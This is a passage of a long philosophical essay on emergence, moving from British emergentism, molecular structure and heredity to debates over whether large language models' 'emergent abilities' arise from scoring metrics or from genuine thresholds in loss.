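Some philosophers doubt that the derivation exists even in principle. Their argument starts from the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, which most molecular calculations use. Nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons and move much more slowly, so the chemist first treats them as fixed and solves the equation for the electrons alone. Repeating this for other positions of the nuclei gives an energy for each arrangement. In a stable molecule, the nuclei are arranged so that any small shift raises the energy. Heitler and London's curve is the simplest example, because only one distance varies. Larger molecules have far too many possible arrangements to try them all. In practice, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry*, chemists use what they already know about a molecule's structure to choose which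 arrangements to consider.

Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and dimethyl ether, a gas at room temperature, are isomers, which means they contain the same atoms joined differently. Each has two carbon nuclei, six hydrogen nuclei, one oxygen nucleus and 26 electrons. The Hamiltonian, the part of Schrödinger's equation that represents the energy, depends only on which particles are present, so it is the same for both substances. The equations differ only after the chemist has fixed the nuclei in one arrangement or the other. Hendry therefore argues that the chemist has assumed the structure rather than derived it.

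A system's history explains part of this. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are two local energy minima for the same set of particles, and which one is in the flask depends on how it was made. Similarly, Newton's laws don't determine how many planets the sun has, but this isn't usually taken as evidence that solar systems are strongly emergent.

Hendry's other argument, about symmetry, is harder to answer. Electrical forces depend only on distance, so the exact equation for an isolated molecule has no preferred direction, and neither does its lowest-energy solution. For a molecule that can be left-handed or right-handed, that solution is an equal mixture of both. Real molecules have definite shapes, and chemists find a molecule of this kind in one form or the other. This asymmetry enters the calculation only when the chemist fixes the positions of the nuclei. Brian Sutcliffe and Guy Woolley, whose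 work Hendry draws on, object to calling this step an approximation because it changes the mathematical character of the problem.

On the strong emergentist reading, quantum mechanics limits what a molecule can do, and the molecule's structure determines what it does within those limits. The whole would then influence its own parts. Manafu describes this as a version of McLaughlin's configurational forces in which the special term belongs to the Hamiltonian of the whole molecule. Hendry does not commit himself to this reading, but claims only that the scientific evidence supports it at least as well as it supports reduction.

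Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, agrees that nobody can strictly derive molecular structure from quantum mechanics, but sees no need to invoke emergence. The equation used in such derivations describes a molecule alone in the universe, whereas real molecules constantly interact with their surroundings. These interactions quickly destroy any observable sign that the molecule is in a mixture of structures, a process called decoherence. Scerri holds that the mixture then gives way to one definite structure.

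Manafu objects that decoherence alone cannot explain that last step. It spreads the mixture into the surroundings, and something else must explain why anyone finds a single outcome. This is the measurement problem, which physicists have argued over since the 1920s. Miller's *Chemical Reduction and Quantum Interpretation* discusses a 2020 paper in which Alex Franklin and Vanessa Seifert accept that the problem of molecular shape is connected to the measurement problem, and use the connection against Hendry. They argue that each of three well-known solutions to the measurement problem would also account for molecular shape, without any special chemical law. Hendry has replied that it is unclear what a mixture of two isomers would physically be.

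Franklin and Seifert seem to me to have the better of this exchange, at least on the question Broad asked.

 Even if the measurement problem needs a new law of nature, that law would apply to all quantum systems and not just to molecules.

Other gaps are less dramatic. Quantum mechanics explains how many electrons each group can hold, but according to Scerri it does not yield the lengths of the periodic table's rows, which depend on the order in which the groups fill. He also complains that chemists seldom calculate the error in their approximations without consulting experiment. The chemist Eugen Schwarz replies that theorists can in principle derive every well-defined numerical property of the elements, and he blames the trouble on vague chemical concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers of chemistry reject the claim that chemical theory as a whole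 follows from physics. They could still think that the particles and their laws fix every chemical fact.

### Heredity

Biologists could explain reproduction without settling this dispute. As Broad noted, a mechanist in biology need only claim that living bodies consist of ordinary materials and behave as the chemistry of those materials implies, not that all matter is one kind of stuff obeying one simple law.

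Broad used reproduction as his example of something that might need a trans-ordinal law. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty found that purified DNA could carry an inherited trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Nine years later James Watson and Francis Crick, relying partly on X-ray work by Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins, worked out the structure of DNA. It has two strands, each a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases and written A, T, G and C. Because of their shapes and the weak bonds they form, A pairs with T and G with C, so a strand that reads ATGC must lie opposite one that reads TACG. Watson and Crick remarked that this pairing "immediately suggests a possible copying mechanism for the genetic material". If the strands separate and each collects matching bases, the result is two copies of the original.

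In 1958, Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl tested whether every new DNA molecule has one old strand and one new one. They grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, so that all their DNA was heavy, and then moved them to ordinary nitrogen. After one round of copying, all the DNA was of intermediate weight. After two rounds, half was intermediate and half was light. Both results are what this kind of copying would produce.

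Arthur Kornberg extracted a bacterial enzyme that copies DNA in a test tube. In 1967 he and his colleagues used it to copy the DNA of a virus, and the copies could infect bacteria. DNA could therefore be copied outside a living organism, though the enzyme still came from one. Nobody had predicted reproduction from the chemistry of non-living matter alone, as Broad's archangel would have to. The evidence against a trans-ordinal law is that each step biologists isolated turned out to be ordinary chemistry.

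Copying explains how offspring get their parents' genes, but not what genes do. During the 1960s biologists found that cells read the bases in threes, and that most triplets stand for one of the twenty amino acids from which cells build proteins. They had to discover by experiment which amino acid each triplet stands for, because it could not be deduced from the triplets alone. The code depends on particular molecules in the cell that match triplets to amino acids, and changing those molecules changes the code. It is therefore not one of Broad's "unique and ultimate" laws, though it might look like one.

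François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained in 1961 how a cell can switch genes on and off. The bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes for digesting lactose, the sugar in milk, mainly when lactose is available. Without lactose, a protein called a repressor binds to the DNA and blocks the genes for these enzymes. When lactose arrives, the cell converts some of it into a molecule that attaches to the repressor and changes its shape, so the repressor comes off the DNA. Each step in this seemingly sensible response to food depends on whether one molecule fits another.

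By the late 1960s, biologists could explain in outline how simple organisms copy, read and control their genes. Explaining how a fertilised egg becomes an animal took decades more, because the process involves thousands of genes that control one another in different cells at different times. Much of it remains unexplained.

Scientists learned what determines a protein's shape decades before they could predict it accurately. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded enzyme can refold by itself in a test tube, so its sequence of amino acids must determine its shape under those conditions. No program predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods until DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so in 2020. AlphaFold 2 had learned from a large collection of known structures, which makes it more like Broad's organic chemist, who generalises from other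 compounds, than like his archangel.

In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium with a genome reduced to 473 genes. It grew and divided, and the team knew its complete DNA sequence, but they did not know what 149 of the genes did.

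## Did those explanations end British emergentism, or did philosophical criticism?

In *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992, reprinted in Bedau and Paul Humphreys's anthology *Emergence*), McLaughlin argues that advances in science ended the doctrine, which he considers coherent and free of philosophical mistakes. Broad's book came out in 1925, and within three years physicists had worked out quantum mechanics and begun to explain chemical bonds with it. Molecular biologists later did much the same for heredity. McLaughlin thinks it is no coincidence that Broad's book was the last major work in the tradition.

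He does not claim that quantum mechanics contradicts emergentism. Physicists have to supply the Hamiltonian in Schrödinger's equation themselves, and nothing in the equation rules out an extra energy that appears only when particles form a molecule or a cell. The trouble is that nobody has found any evidence of one. McLaughlin therefore calls the doctrine enormously implausible, not impossible. He even thinks Broad was right that chemists could never explain bonding by adding up the properties of single electrons. (A mechanist who accepts any rule of combination learned from other wholes can still claim the bond as a success.)

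*The philosophical complaint against emergence* grants that emergentism is probably coherent, but objects that Broad and McLaughlin have shown only that it doesn't contradict itself. Similarly, someone could explain clearly what an uncaused change would be without showing that one could happen.

McLaughlin's explanation of the decline became the standard one, and his essay had more than 900 citations by July 2024. Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025) reject that explanation in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. They dispute only why people gave up emergentism and leave aside whether it is false.

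### The evidence from the time

Philosophers attacked the doctrine almost as soon as it became popular. In 1924 the journal *Mind* published a paper questioning the logic of Morgan's version. In 1926 speakers debated emergence at an international congress at Harvard and at a symposium of the Aristotelian Society. Bertrand Russell, Rudolf Carnap and Ernest Nagel were hostile to it. Carnap and Nagel belonged to logical empiricism, a movement whose members wanted to rid philosophy of untestable metaphysics and to show that the sciences form a single system. A doctrine of separate levels joined by unexplainable laws conflicted with both aims. Hilbert and Sartenaer add that emergence came back into fashion in the 1960s and 1970s, as logical empiricism was losing its influence.

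Some emergentists welcomed quantum theory. The entomologist W. M. Wheeler told the Harvard congress that it was one of several developments that were evidence of emergence. In 1931 the South African statesman J. C. Smuts told the British Association that quanta and living things both behave as wholes, and that an electron inside an atom is no longer a distinct electron.

Several founders of quantum theory were also unsympathetic to reduction. Bohr held that physicists need both the wave description and the particle description of light and matter, although the two never apply at once. He called such descriptions complementary and extended the idea to biology and psychology. In 1933 he wrote that biologists have to start from life as "an elementary fact that cannot be explained", a view much like Alexander's. Pascual Jordan went further and argued that quantum mechanics supported the existence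 of souls or entelechies. McLaughlin himself reports, second-hand, that Schrödinger kept encouraging the vitalist Driesch for a while after publishing his equation.

Hilbert and Sartenaer also checked McLaughlin's sources. McLaughlin names two earlier philosophers, Herbert Feigl and Nagel, who saw quantum mechanics as a challenge to emergentism. He found both after essentially finishing his essay. But in 1958 Feigl still called the reduction of biology to quantum physics a "risky and speculative guess", and Nagel's remark concerns heat in solids. Neither describes anyone abandoning emergentism because of quantum mechanics, and Hilbert and Sartenaer found no such description when they searched the literature.

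This seriously weakens McLaughlin's claim about what caused the decline, but the case for the rival explanation also has gaps. Wheeler spoke in 1926, a year before Heitler and London published their explanation of the chemical bond, so his enthusiasm can't show how emergentists reacted to it. Bohr's remark was about life, not silver chloride. The antireductionist physicists Hilbert and Sartenaer list do not include Dirac, who thought the laws behind all of chemistry were already known. Hilbert and Sartenaer also name no emergentist who gave up the view because of a philosophical argument, and McLaughlin names none who gave it up because of quantum mechanics.

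Even the date of the decline is uncertain. Jeffrey Goldstein, introducing a reprint of Pepper's *Emergence*, says the movement had died out by the mid-1930s. If so, the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 came much too late to have contributed. But in *The status of emergence* (1942), Henle still wrote of the idea that "there can be little doubt as to its truth". Hilbert and Sartenaer count Henle among the critics whose logical analysis exposed the doctrine's faults, which suggests that its critics and supporters were less separate than their account implies.

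Some of the best testimony comes from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, two logical empiricists who wrote about emergence in 1948. They said that most scientists rejected the traditional doctrine because it was theoretically sterile and encouraged "an attitude of resignation", and they did not mention quantum mechanics as a reason. To rebut Broad on silver chloride, they cited the periodic table. Dmitri Mendeleev had used it in 1871 to predict an unknown element, germanium, and properties of several of its compounds. Chemists found the element in 1886, so Broad could have read about all this before he wrote his book.

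The two causes are also hard to separate. Bedau and Humphreys say that interest in emergence waned partly because people believed physics had absorbed large parts of chemistry. That belief would have made the logical empiricists' hopes for a unified science more attractive. Politics may also have mattered, since holistic doctrines became suspect after Nazism. Philosophical hostility probably did more than quantum mechanics to make emergentism unpopular in the 1930s, though the evidence is limited.

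McLaughlin's case is stronger on the separate question of whether the science was evidence against the doctrine. Even if no emergentist ever read Heitler and London, the later calculations left almost no room for a special force in the hydrogen molecule.

### Pepper's dilemma and Kim's

Stephen Pepper published the best-known early objection in 1926. He imagined describing nature with a set of variables, such as the positions of particles, and laws that relate them. If something emerges, either the old variables obey a new law or new variables have appeared. Pepper thought a new law for the old variables would only modify the existing laws. If new variables are related to the old ones, physicists can express them in terms of the old ones, and they "drop down and take their place among the lower level variables". If they are unrelated, they are epiphenomena, by-products that make no difference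 to anything below them.

McLaughlin's configurational forces are a good test of this argument. Such a force depends on the atoms' positions, so a physicist could write it as a function of the old variables, g*ᵢ*(x₁, …, x*ₙ*). Pepper would conclude that nothing has emerged and that the earlier law of motion was incomplete. Broad could accept all of this. He claimed that nobody could discover the function without studying wholes of that kind, and writing it in terms of positions doesn't make it easier to discover. Pepper's argument is a bigger problem for Broad's other example, the smell of ammonia, because a smell that moves no atoms looks like an epiphenomenon.

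Goldstein accuses Pepper of assuming what he set out to prove, namely that rearranging old things can never produce anything new. He points out that physicists now routinely introduce new variables. When iron cools and becomes magnetic, for example, they track an "order parameter", which is zero when the atoms' spins point in all directions and one when they all line up. The example shows that such variables are useful, but the order parameter is an average over the spins, so it is still a function of the old variables, as Pepper said it would be.

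Jaegwon Kim later developed a similar dilemma into what many philosophers regard as the most serious challenge to emergentism. His argument starts from the principle that causing a higher-level property requires causing the conditions it arises from. For example, a sculptor makes a block of marble beautiful by giving it the right shape and texture, and a bee sting causes pain by causing a certain state of the nervous system.

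Suppose the pain then causes fear. By the same principle, it must do so by causing the brain state from which fear arises. But the pain arises from a brain state too, and if ordinary physics accounts for everything that happens in a brain, the first brain state is enough to produce the second without any contribution from the pain. An emergentist can reply that the pain is the brain state, which is reductive materialism, or that the pain acts on the brain from outside ordinary physics, which is close to dualism.

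Kim accepts that wholes can do things their parts cannot. For example, a one-kilogram vase that falls from a window has effects that no smaller piece of it could have. He objects to the idea that a property could depend entirely on lower-level conditions and yet add causal powers that those conditions lack. He based his account of the early doctrine mainly on Morgan. Hilbert and Sartenaer (2026), in *Once Upon a Time in Emergentism*, doubt that the standard modern version of the doctrine matches what Morgan meant.

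Kim's argument assumes that ordinary physics accounts for everything in the brain. Someone who believes in configurational forces denies this, and only evidence can settle who is right. The argument therefore needs support from the discoveries McLaughlin emphasizes. Kim himself says the emergentists chose the wrong examples in chemistry and biology, which he calls an understandable mistake before solid-state physics and molecular biology. He thinks conscious experience is the most promising remaining candidate for emergence.

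### Everywhere, nowhere, and natural piety

Critics also complained that emergence was either too easy to find or too hard. Some of the emergentists' examples were ordinary. Bain pointed out that tripling a dose of medicine doesn't make a patient recover three times as fast, and Broad noted that table salt is edible although its elements are poisonous. If such cases count, emergence is everywhere. The more impressive examples were life and consciousness, but scientists understood these poorly, so emergence might be just a name for gaps in their knowledge.

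This criticism works well against Mill and Lewes, who counted any effect as emergent if it was not the sum of its causes' separate effects. For example, methane burning in oxygen produces carbon dioxide and water, which are not the sum of anything the two gases do separately. McLaughlin agrees that emergents of this kind exist and are common. They are also compatible with mechanism, since chemists can explain the reaction.

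This criticism works less well against Broad. According to Hilbert and Sartenaer, critics such as Charles Baylis and Walter Stace asked why people should be able to know the laws of motion without experience, but not the laws of chemistry. Broad had not claimed that they could. He thought that nobody could deduce even the rule for combining forces from the laws of the separate forces, and that people accept the rule because experience has verified it. Mechanics differed from chemistry because its rules had held for a vast range of other wholes. If emergence turned out to be rare or absent by that test, the doctrine would be false but not confused.

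Alexander's phrase "natural piety" and Morgan's advice to "consider and bow the head" did emergentism more damage. Both sounded to critics like instructions to stop looking for explanations. Biologists who followed such instructions would have had no reason to search for the mechanism of heredity.

The emergentists were less dogmatic than these phrases suggest. Alexander allowed that if electrons turned out to explain how chemical elements behave, the elements would have no emergent qualities. Every science also accepts some laws without explanation, at least for a time. McLaughlin closes his essay by saying that the fundamental forces all seem to act at the subatomic level, and that people must accept this remarkable fact with natural piety. It is hard to know when to stop looking for an explanation, because failing to find one doesn't by itself show whether something is a basic law or something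 the next generation could explain.

### Emergence relative to a theory

Hempel and Oppenheim tried to remove the mystery from emergence by redefining it. They held that it makes no sense to call a property emergent without saying what it supposedly cannot be derived from. They defined a property of an object as emergent relative to a theory T, a choice of parts Pt and a list of attributes G if nobody can use T to deduce it from a complete description of those parts in terms of those attributes.

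Each of the three makes a difference. The choice of parts matters because the volume of a brick wall can be found by adding the volumes of its bricks, but not by adding the volumes of its molecules. The list of attributes matters because one property of hydrogen is that it forms a transparent liquid when suitably combined with oxygen. If the list includes that property, it follows trivially that water is transparent, so the list must leave out such entries.

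Hempel and Oppenheim showed why the theory matters with the example of sarco-lactic acid, which in solution rotates the plane of polarized light. A chemist who knows only which elements the acid contains can't predict this. Learning that each molecule has a carbon atom bonded to four different atoms or groups lets the chemist predict it, but only with a theory that links such carbon atoms to the rotation of light.

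Nagel's 1952 remark about solids is a cleaner example. The specific heat of a solid is the heat needed to warm a given quantity of it by one degree. Classical physics predicts the same value per atom for simple solids at every temperature, but diamond at room temperature has only about a quarter of that value, and the values for all solids fall towards zero as they get colder. In 1907 Einstein explained the drop by assuming that atoms can take up energy of vibration only in fixed amounts. In a passage that Hilbert and Sartenaer quote, Nagel concluded that under quantum mechanics the way a solid responds to heat counts as a sum of what its parts do, but under classical physics the same behaviour does not.

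Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that emergence is a sign of how much people know at a given time, not a feature of things. That is true of emergence as they define it, but Broad meant something different, since his archangel was not limited to the theories of 1925.

Whether a property is emergent depends on which laws the theory may include. If the theory may include a law that silver and chlorine, arranged in a certain way, make a compound with certain properties, then those properties are never emergent. Broad ruled this out by allowing only laws that people could learn from other wholes. He claimed that no true theory limited to such laws, however advanced, would yield the properties of silver chloride. This claim about nature could have been true, but the failure of current theories is poor evidence for it, as the case of diamond shows.

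### Why the cause of the decline matters

If McLaughlin is right, the emergentists' view was reasonable given the evidence they had, and a later theory showed it was wrong. The lesson would be to treat "nobody can derive this" as a claim about current theories, and to ask what a better theory of the parts would have to include. Such a theory may arrive suddenly, as it did when Heitler and London published two years after Broad's chapter on silver chloride.

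If Hilbert and Sartenaer are right, the decline of emergentism is weak evidence about whether anything is strongly emergent, because the doctrine lost to a philosophical movement that later lost influence itself. Anyone who uses this history to argue against emergence, in AI or elsewhere, would then have to rely on the hydrogen calculations and the copying of DNA, not on emergentism's unpopularity. The lesson for people who still want to call something emergent would be to say which parts, attributes and theory they mean.

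## How much of the abruptness in AI abilities comes from the way they are measured?

Hempel and Oppenheim wanted anyone who calls a property emergent to say which theory it can't be derived from. For AI abilities, the scoring rule also matters, because the same answers can show a sudden jump under one rule and gradual improvement under another.

### The evidence from 2022

Wei and colleagues gathered published results instead of training new models. Most came from five families of language models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. For each task, they plotted scores against training compute and looked for the flat stretch and later rise that their definition requires.

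Many of the tasks came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. On its arithmetic questions, GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute. Their scores then rose sharply, at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for LaMDA. Another example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than that.

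In a test called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and OpenAI suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and three times as many parameters.

The table gives the size at which some of these abilities appeared in one family of models.

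| Ability | Family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems, with a prompt that shows worked steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
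| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

There is no single size at which models gain new abilities. Even within one task, size doesn't reliably predict performance. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not.

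Two members of the team also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, and admitted that "near-random" is partly a matter of judgement. Arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent relatively rarely, which surprised them because some of the earliest examples of emergence came from arithmetic.

Wei and colleagues suspected that scoring might partly explain the abruptness. For six BIG-Bench tasks that looked emergent in LaMDA, they also measured the loss on the correct answers. On all six, the loss improved with scale even among small models whose scores were stuck near chance, so these models were improving in a way the scores didn't show. But on three tasks where the model writes its own answer, scores that give partial credit jumped too. Other emergent tasks were multiple choice, where an answer can't be partly correct. They concluded that scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

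### Getting every token right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, thought it might explain a great deal more. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that the answer is L tokens long. (L stands for length here, not loss.) Exact-match accuracy counts the answer only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, then

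exact-match accuracy ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that mistakes aren't really independent, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published curves. A gentler score is token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. On average this is about L(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
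|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 adds only 3 percentage points to exact-match accuracy, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, half as big an improvement, adds about 45. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would think the models had learned almost nothing for a long time and then nearly everything at once.

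The formula also connects the score to scaling laws. If the loss on each answer token is ℓ, then p = e^(−ℓ), so exact-match accuracy is e^(−Lℓ). Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that ℓ falls as a power of model size. Under that assumption, the negative logarithm of the accuracy, Lℓ, should fall as the same power of size, however long the answer is.

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition fit this well. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got 0.9% right and the 13-billion-parameter model got 8.4%, so the negative logarithm of accuracy fell from 4.71 to 2.48 as the size roughly doubled. At the same proportional rate of decline, it would reach 0.20 at 175 billion parameters, or 82% accuracy. The actual score was 80.4%. A straight line through the same two raw scores, plotted against the logarithm of size, gives only about 38%. For two-digit addition, the first method gives 99.6%,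 and the actual score was 100%. These calculations use only two points each, and it is easy to find a formula that works once the answer is known. Still, this well-known jump is about what steady improvement would have produced.

Small test sets make the effect worse. A test with 100 questions can't register an accuracy between zero and 1%. If p is 0.3, the model gets about one five-token answer in 400 right, so it will probably score zero on such a test. A graph would then show no ability even though the model had a little. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers had tested few large models, so the graphs have gaps where the scores climb.

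### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four publicly queryable GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. Performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped with model size when scored by exact match, but the same answers improved gradually when scored by token edit distance. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

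Berti and colleagues disagree, pointing out that some of the supposedly smooth curves are irregular and that accuracy on the longer answers still climbs from below 10% to nearly 100%. They think a logarithmic axis only makes the climb look gentler. They are right about the size of the climb, but Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny it. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that exact-match accuracy rises as steeply as a gradual improvement in p would make it rise, and a logarithmic axis is a sensible way to check that. Berti and colleagues make a better complaint when they object that the fit was judged by eye, with no statistical test reported. The largest model was also 26 times the size of the next one, so the curve can't reveal a jump between those two sizes.

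Most of the other models were private, so for these Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-Bench results. They used an emergence score that compares the whole range of a family's results with a typical step between one model and the next larger one:

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps)

Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench's task designers preferred, at most 5 showed possible emergence, based on a cutoff score of 100. (The score is negative if performance falls as models get larger.) Berti and colleagues consider this cutoff far too strict. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump.

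Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities doesn't depend on a cutoff. More than 92% of the BIG-Bench cases on it came from two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues say that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the other metrics show no sign of the jumps. Without those other scores, the 92% figure could simply reflect how often BIG-Bench tasks use the two metrics.

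They then rescored some of the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown emergent abilities, this time using the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gave and the ideal ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower scores are better.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, think this result is misleading. On a test where each of four options is right equally often, a model that always answers A with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model looks twice as good, but neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues therefore count only improvements beyond the score for even guessing. If they have read the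 scale of the LaMDA graphs correctly, only the largest model beat that score, so the ability still appears late.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but they don't establish that this is what happened in the 2022 results.

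Any cutoff can make gradual improvement look abrupt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses this as A = P(Z > τ), where Z is a score that improves continuously, τ is the cutoff, and A is the ability the benchmark reports. But a benchmark averages over many questions. If some are easy and others hard, models will pass the cutoff on them at different sizes, and the average will rise gradually. The average jumps only if models start getting many of the questions right at about the same size, and a cutoff doesn't explain why they would.

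### Is partial credit what users want?

A smoother metric isn't always a more useful one. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one wrong digit, so it does well on token edit distance, but its answer is off by 7,000. For someone doing accounts, exact match is the more useful measure.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric may depend on what people want. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, goes further and questions how much any single benchmark reveals. Users and policymakers want to know whether a model can do mathematics well enough to file taxes or teach children, and a benchmark score measures that only indirectly.

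Some real tasks resemble exact-match tests in that partial success earns nothing. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step with probability 0.8 succeeds about 1% of the time, one with 0.95 succeeds 36% of the time, and one with 0.99 succeeds 82% of the time. A model that notices its mistakes and tries again will do better. Victims would experience these modest per-step improvements as a sudden change. In one sense the steepness comes from measuring whole attacks instead of steps, but the harm depends on whether the whole attack works. Measuring per-step success can still give warning before any attack succeeds.

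### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues argue that researchers should have been plotting scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Loss is a better measure of how much a model has learned. For example, Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU, with less training compute, because it had learned from more and better text.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" compares models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using the scores of saved versions of each on twelve benchmarks as training went on. It also covers 28 smaller models trained from scratch. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

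On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of maths word problems in English and in Chinese. Du and colleagues also scored the two exams with two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability of the right option, and still found the threshold.

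They therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. When the amount of training text is fixed, loss falls predictably with size, so a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. This would explain the curves that Wei and colleagues collected.

This is the best evidence against a purely metric-based explanation of the benchmark results, but the scores climb gradually past the threshold rather than jumping. The figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained on this text, divided into tokens in this way. Equal loss also doesn't always mean equal ability. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in their emergent abilities.

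### The probability of wrong answers

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues returned to multiple-choice tests and traced the calculation that turns a model's loss into a score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

The calculation starts with the probability the model gives the right option out of everything it might write next, then divides this by the total probability of all the options on offer. The option with the largest share is the model's answer, and the model gets a point if it is right.

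Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong options 0.01. It answers correctly because it gives the right option the highest probability. A larger model gives the right option 0.10 but one wrong option 0.15, so it answers incorrectly even though its loss on the right answer is lower.

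On a benchmark of science questions called ARC Challenge, the group measured how closely the result on each question correlated with training compute. For about 90% of the questions, the correlation between compute and the logarithm of the right option's probability was above 0.75. When the calculation also included the wrong options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. The Brier score gave nearly the same share, and accuracy gave a lower one.

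Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because the changes don't cancel out. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on the mark depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right one. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. The group found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as compute grows, which might make such predictions possible. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

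This result complicates the 2023 advice to use continuous metrics for forecasting, because the Brier score is continuous but still hard to predict. It also affects the dispute with Du and colleagues, because both of their continuous measures depend on the wrong answer options. The raw probability of the right answer might have been rising smoothly while their scores were flat.

Du and colleagues would probably not accept that as progress. They argue that a multiple-choice test is meant to measure whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones, and a model that assigns a higher probability to all four options than before has not improved at this. They cite Xia and colleagues, who found that models' predictions of right and wrong options improved together for most of training and diverged only near the end. Wei and colleagues had seen the same pattern across model sizes in three BIG-Bench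 tasks. Both sides can therefore accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether the ability appeared suddenly, because one side looks at how likely the right answer is and the other at how much likelier it is than the wrong ones.

### Jumps within a single training run

More recent experiments avoid much of this dispute by looking at one token at a time. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of small public models whose developers saved copies throughout training. Each size had ten versions with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting parameters. One task was to predict the next token in a repeated sequence of numbers.

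With a one-token answer, p^L is just p, so the length of the answer can't create a jump. But the probability of the right token still stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing varied with the random seed, and some of the smallest models never learned the task. Larger models usually learned it earlier, and all the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it. Baherwani and colleagues trace the jumps to changes in how the models use earlier tokens.

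Measuring probability can also hide early progress. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would be invisible on an ordinary graph, though it halves the loss. But the loss can change abruptly too. When Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task in which each output depends on a few particular inputs, the loss stayed level for long periods and dropped sharply each time the model learned which inputs determined one of the outputs.

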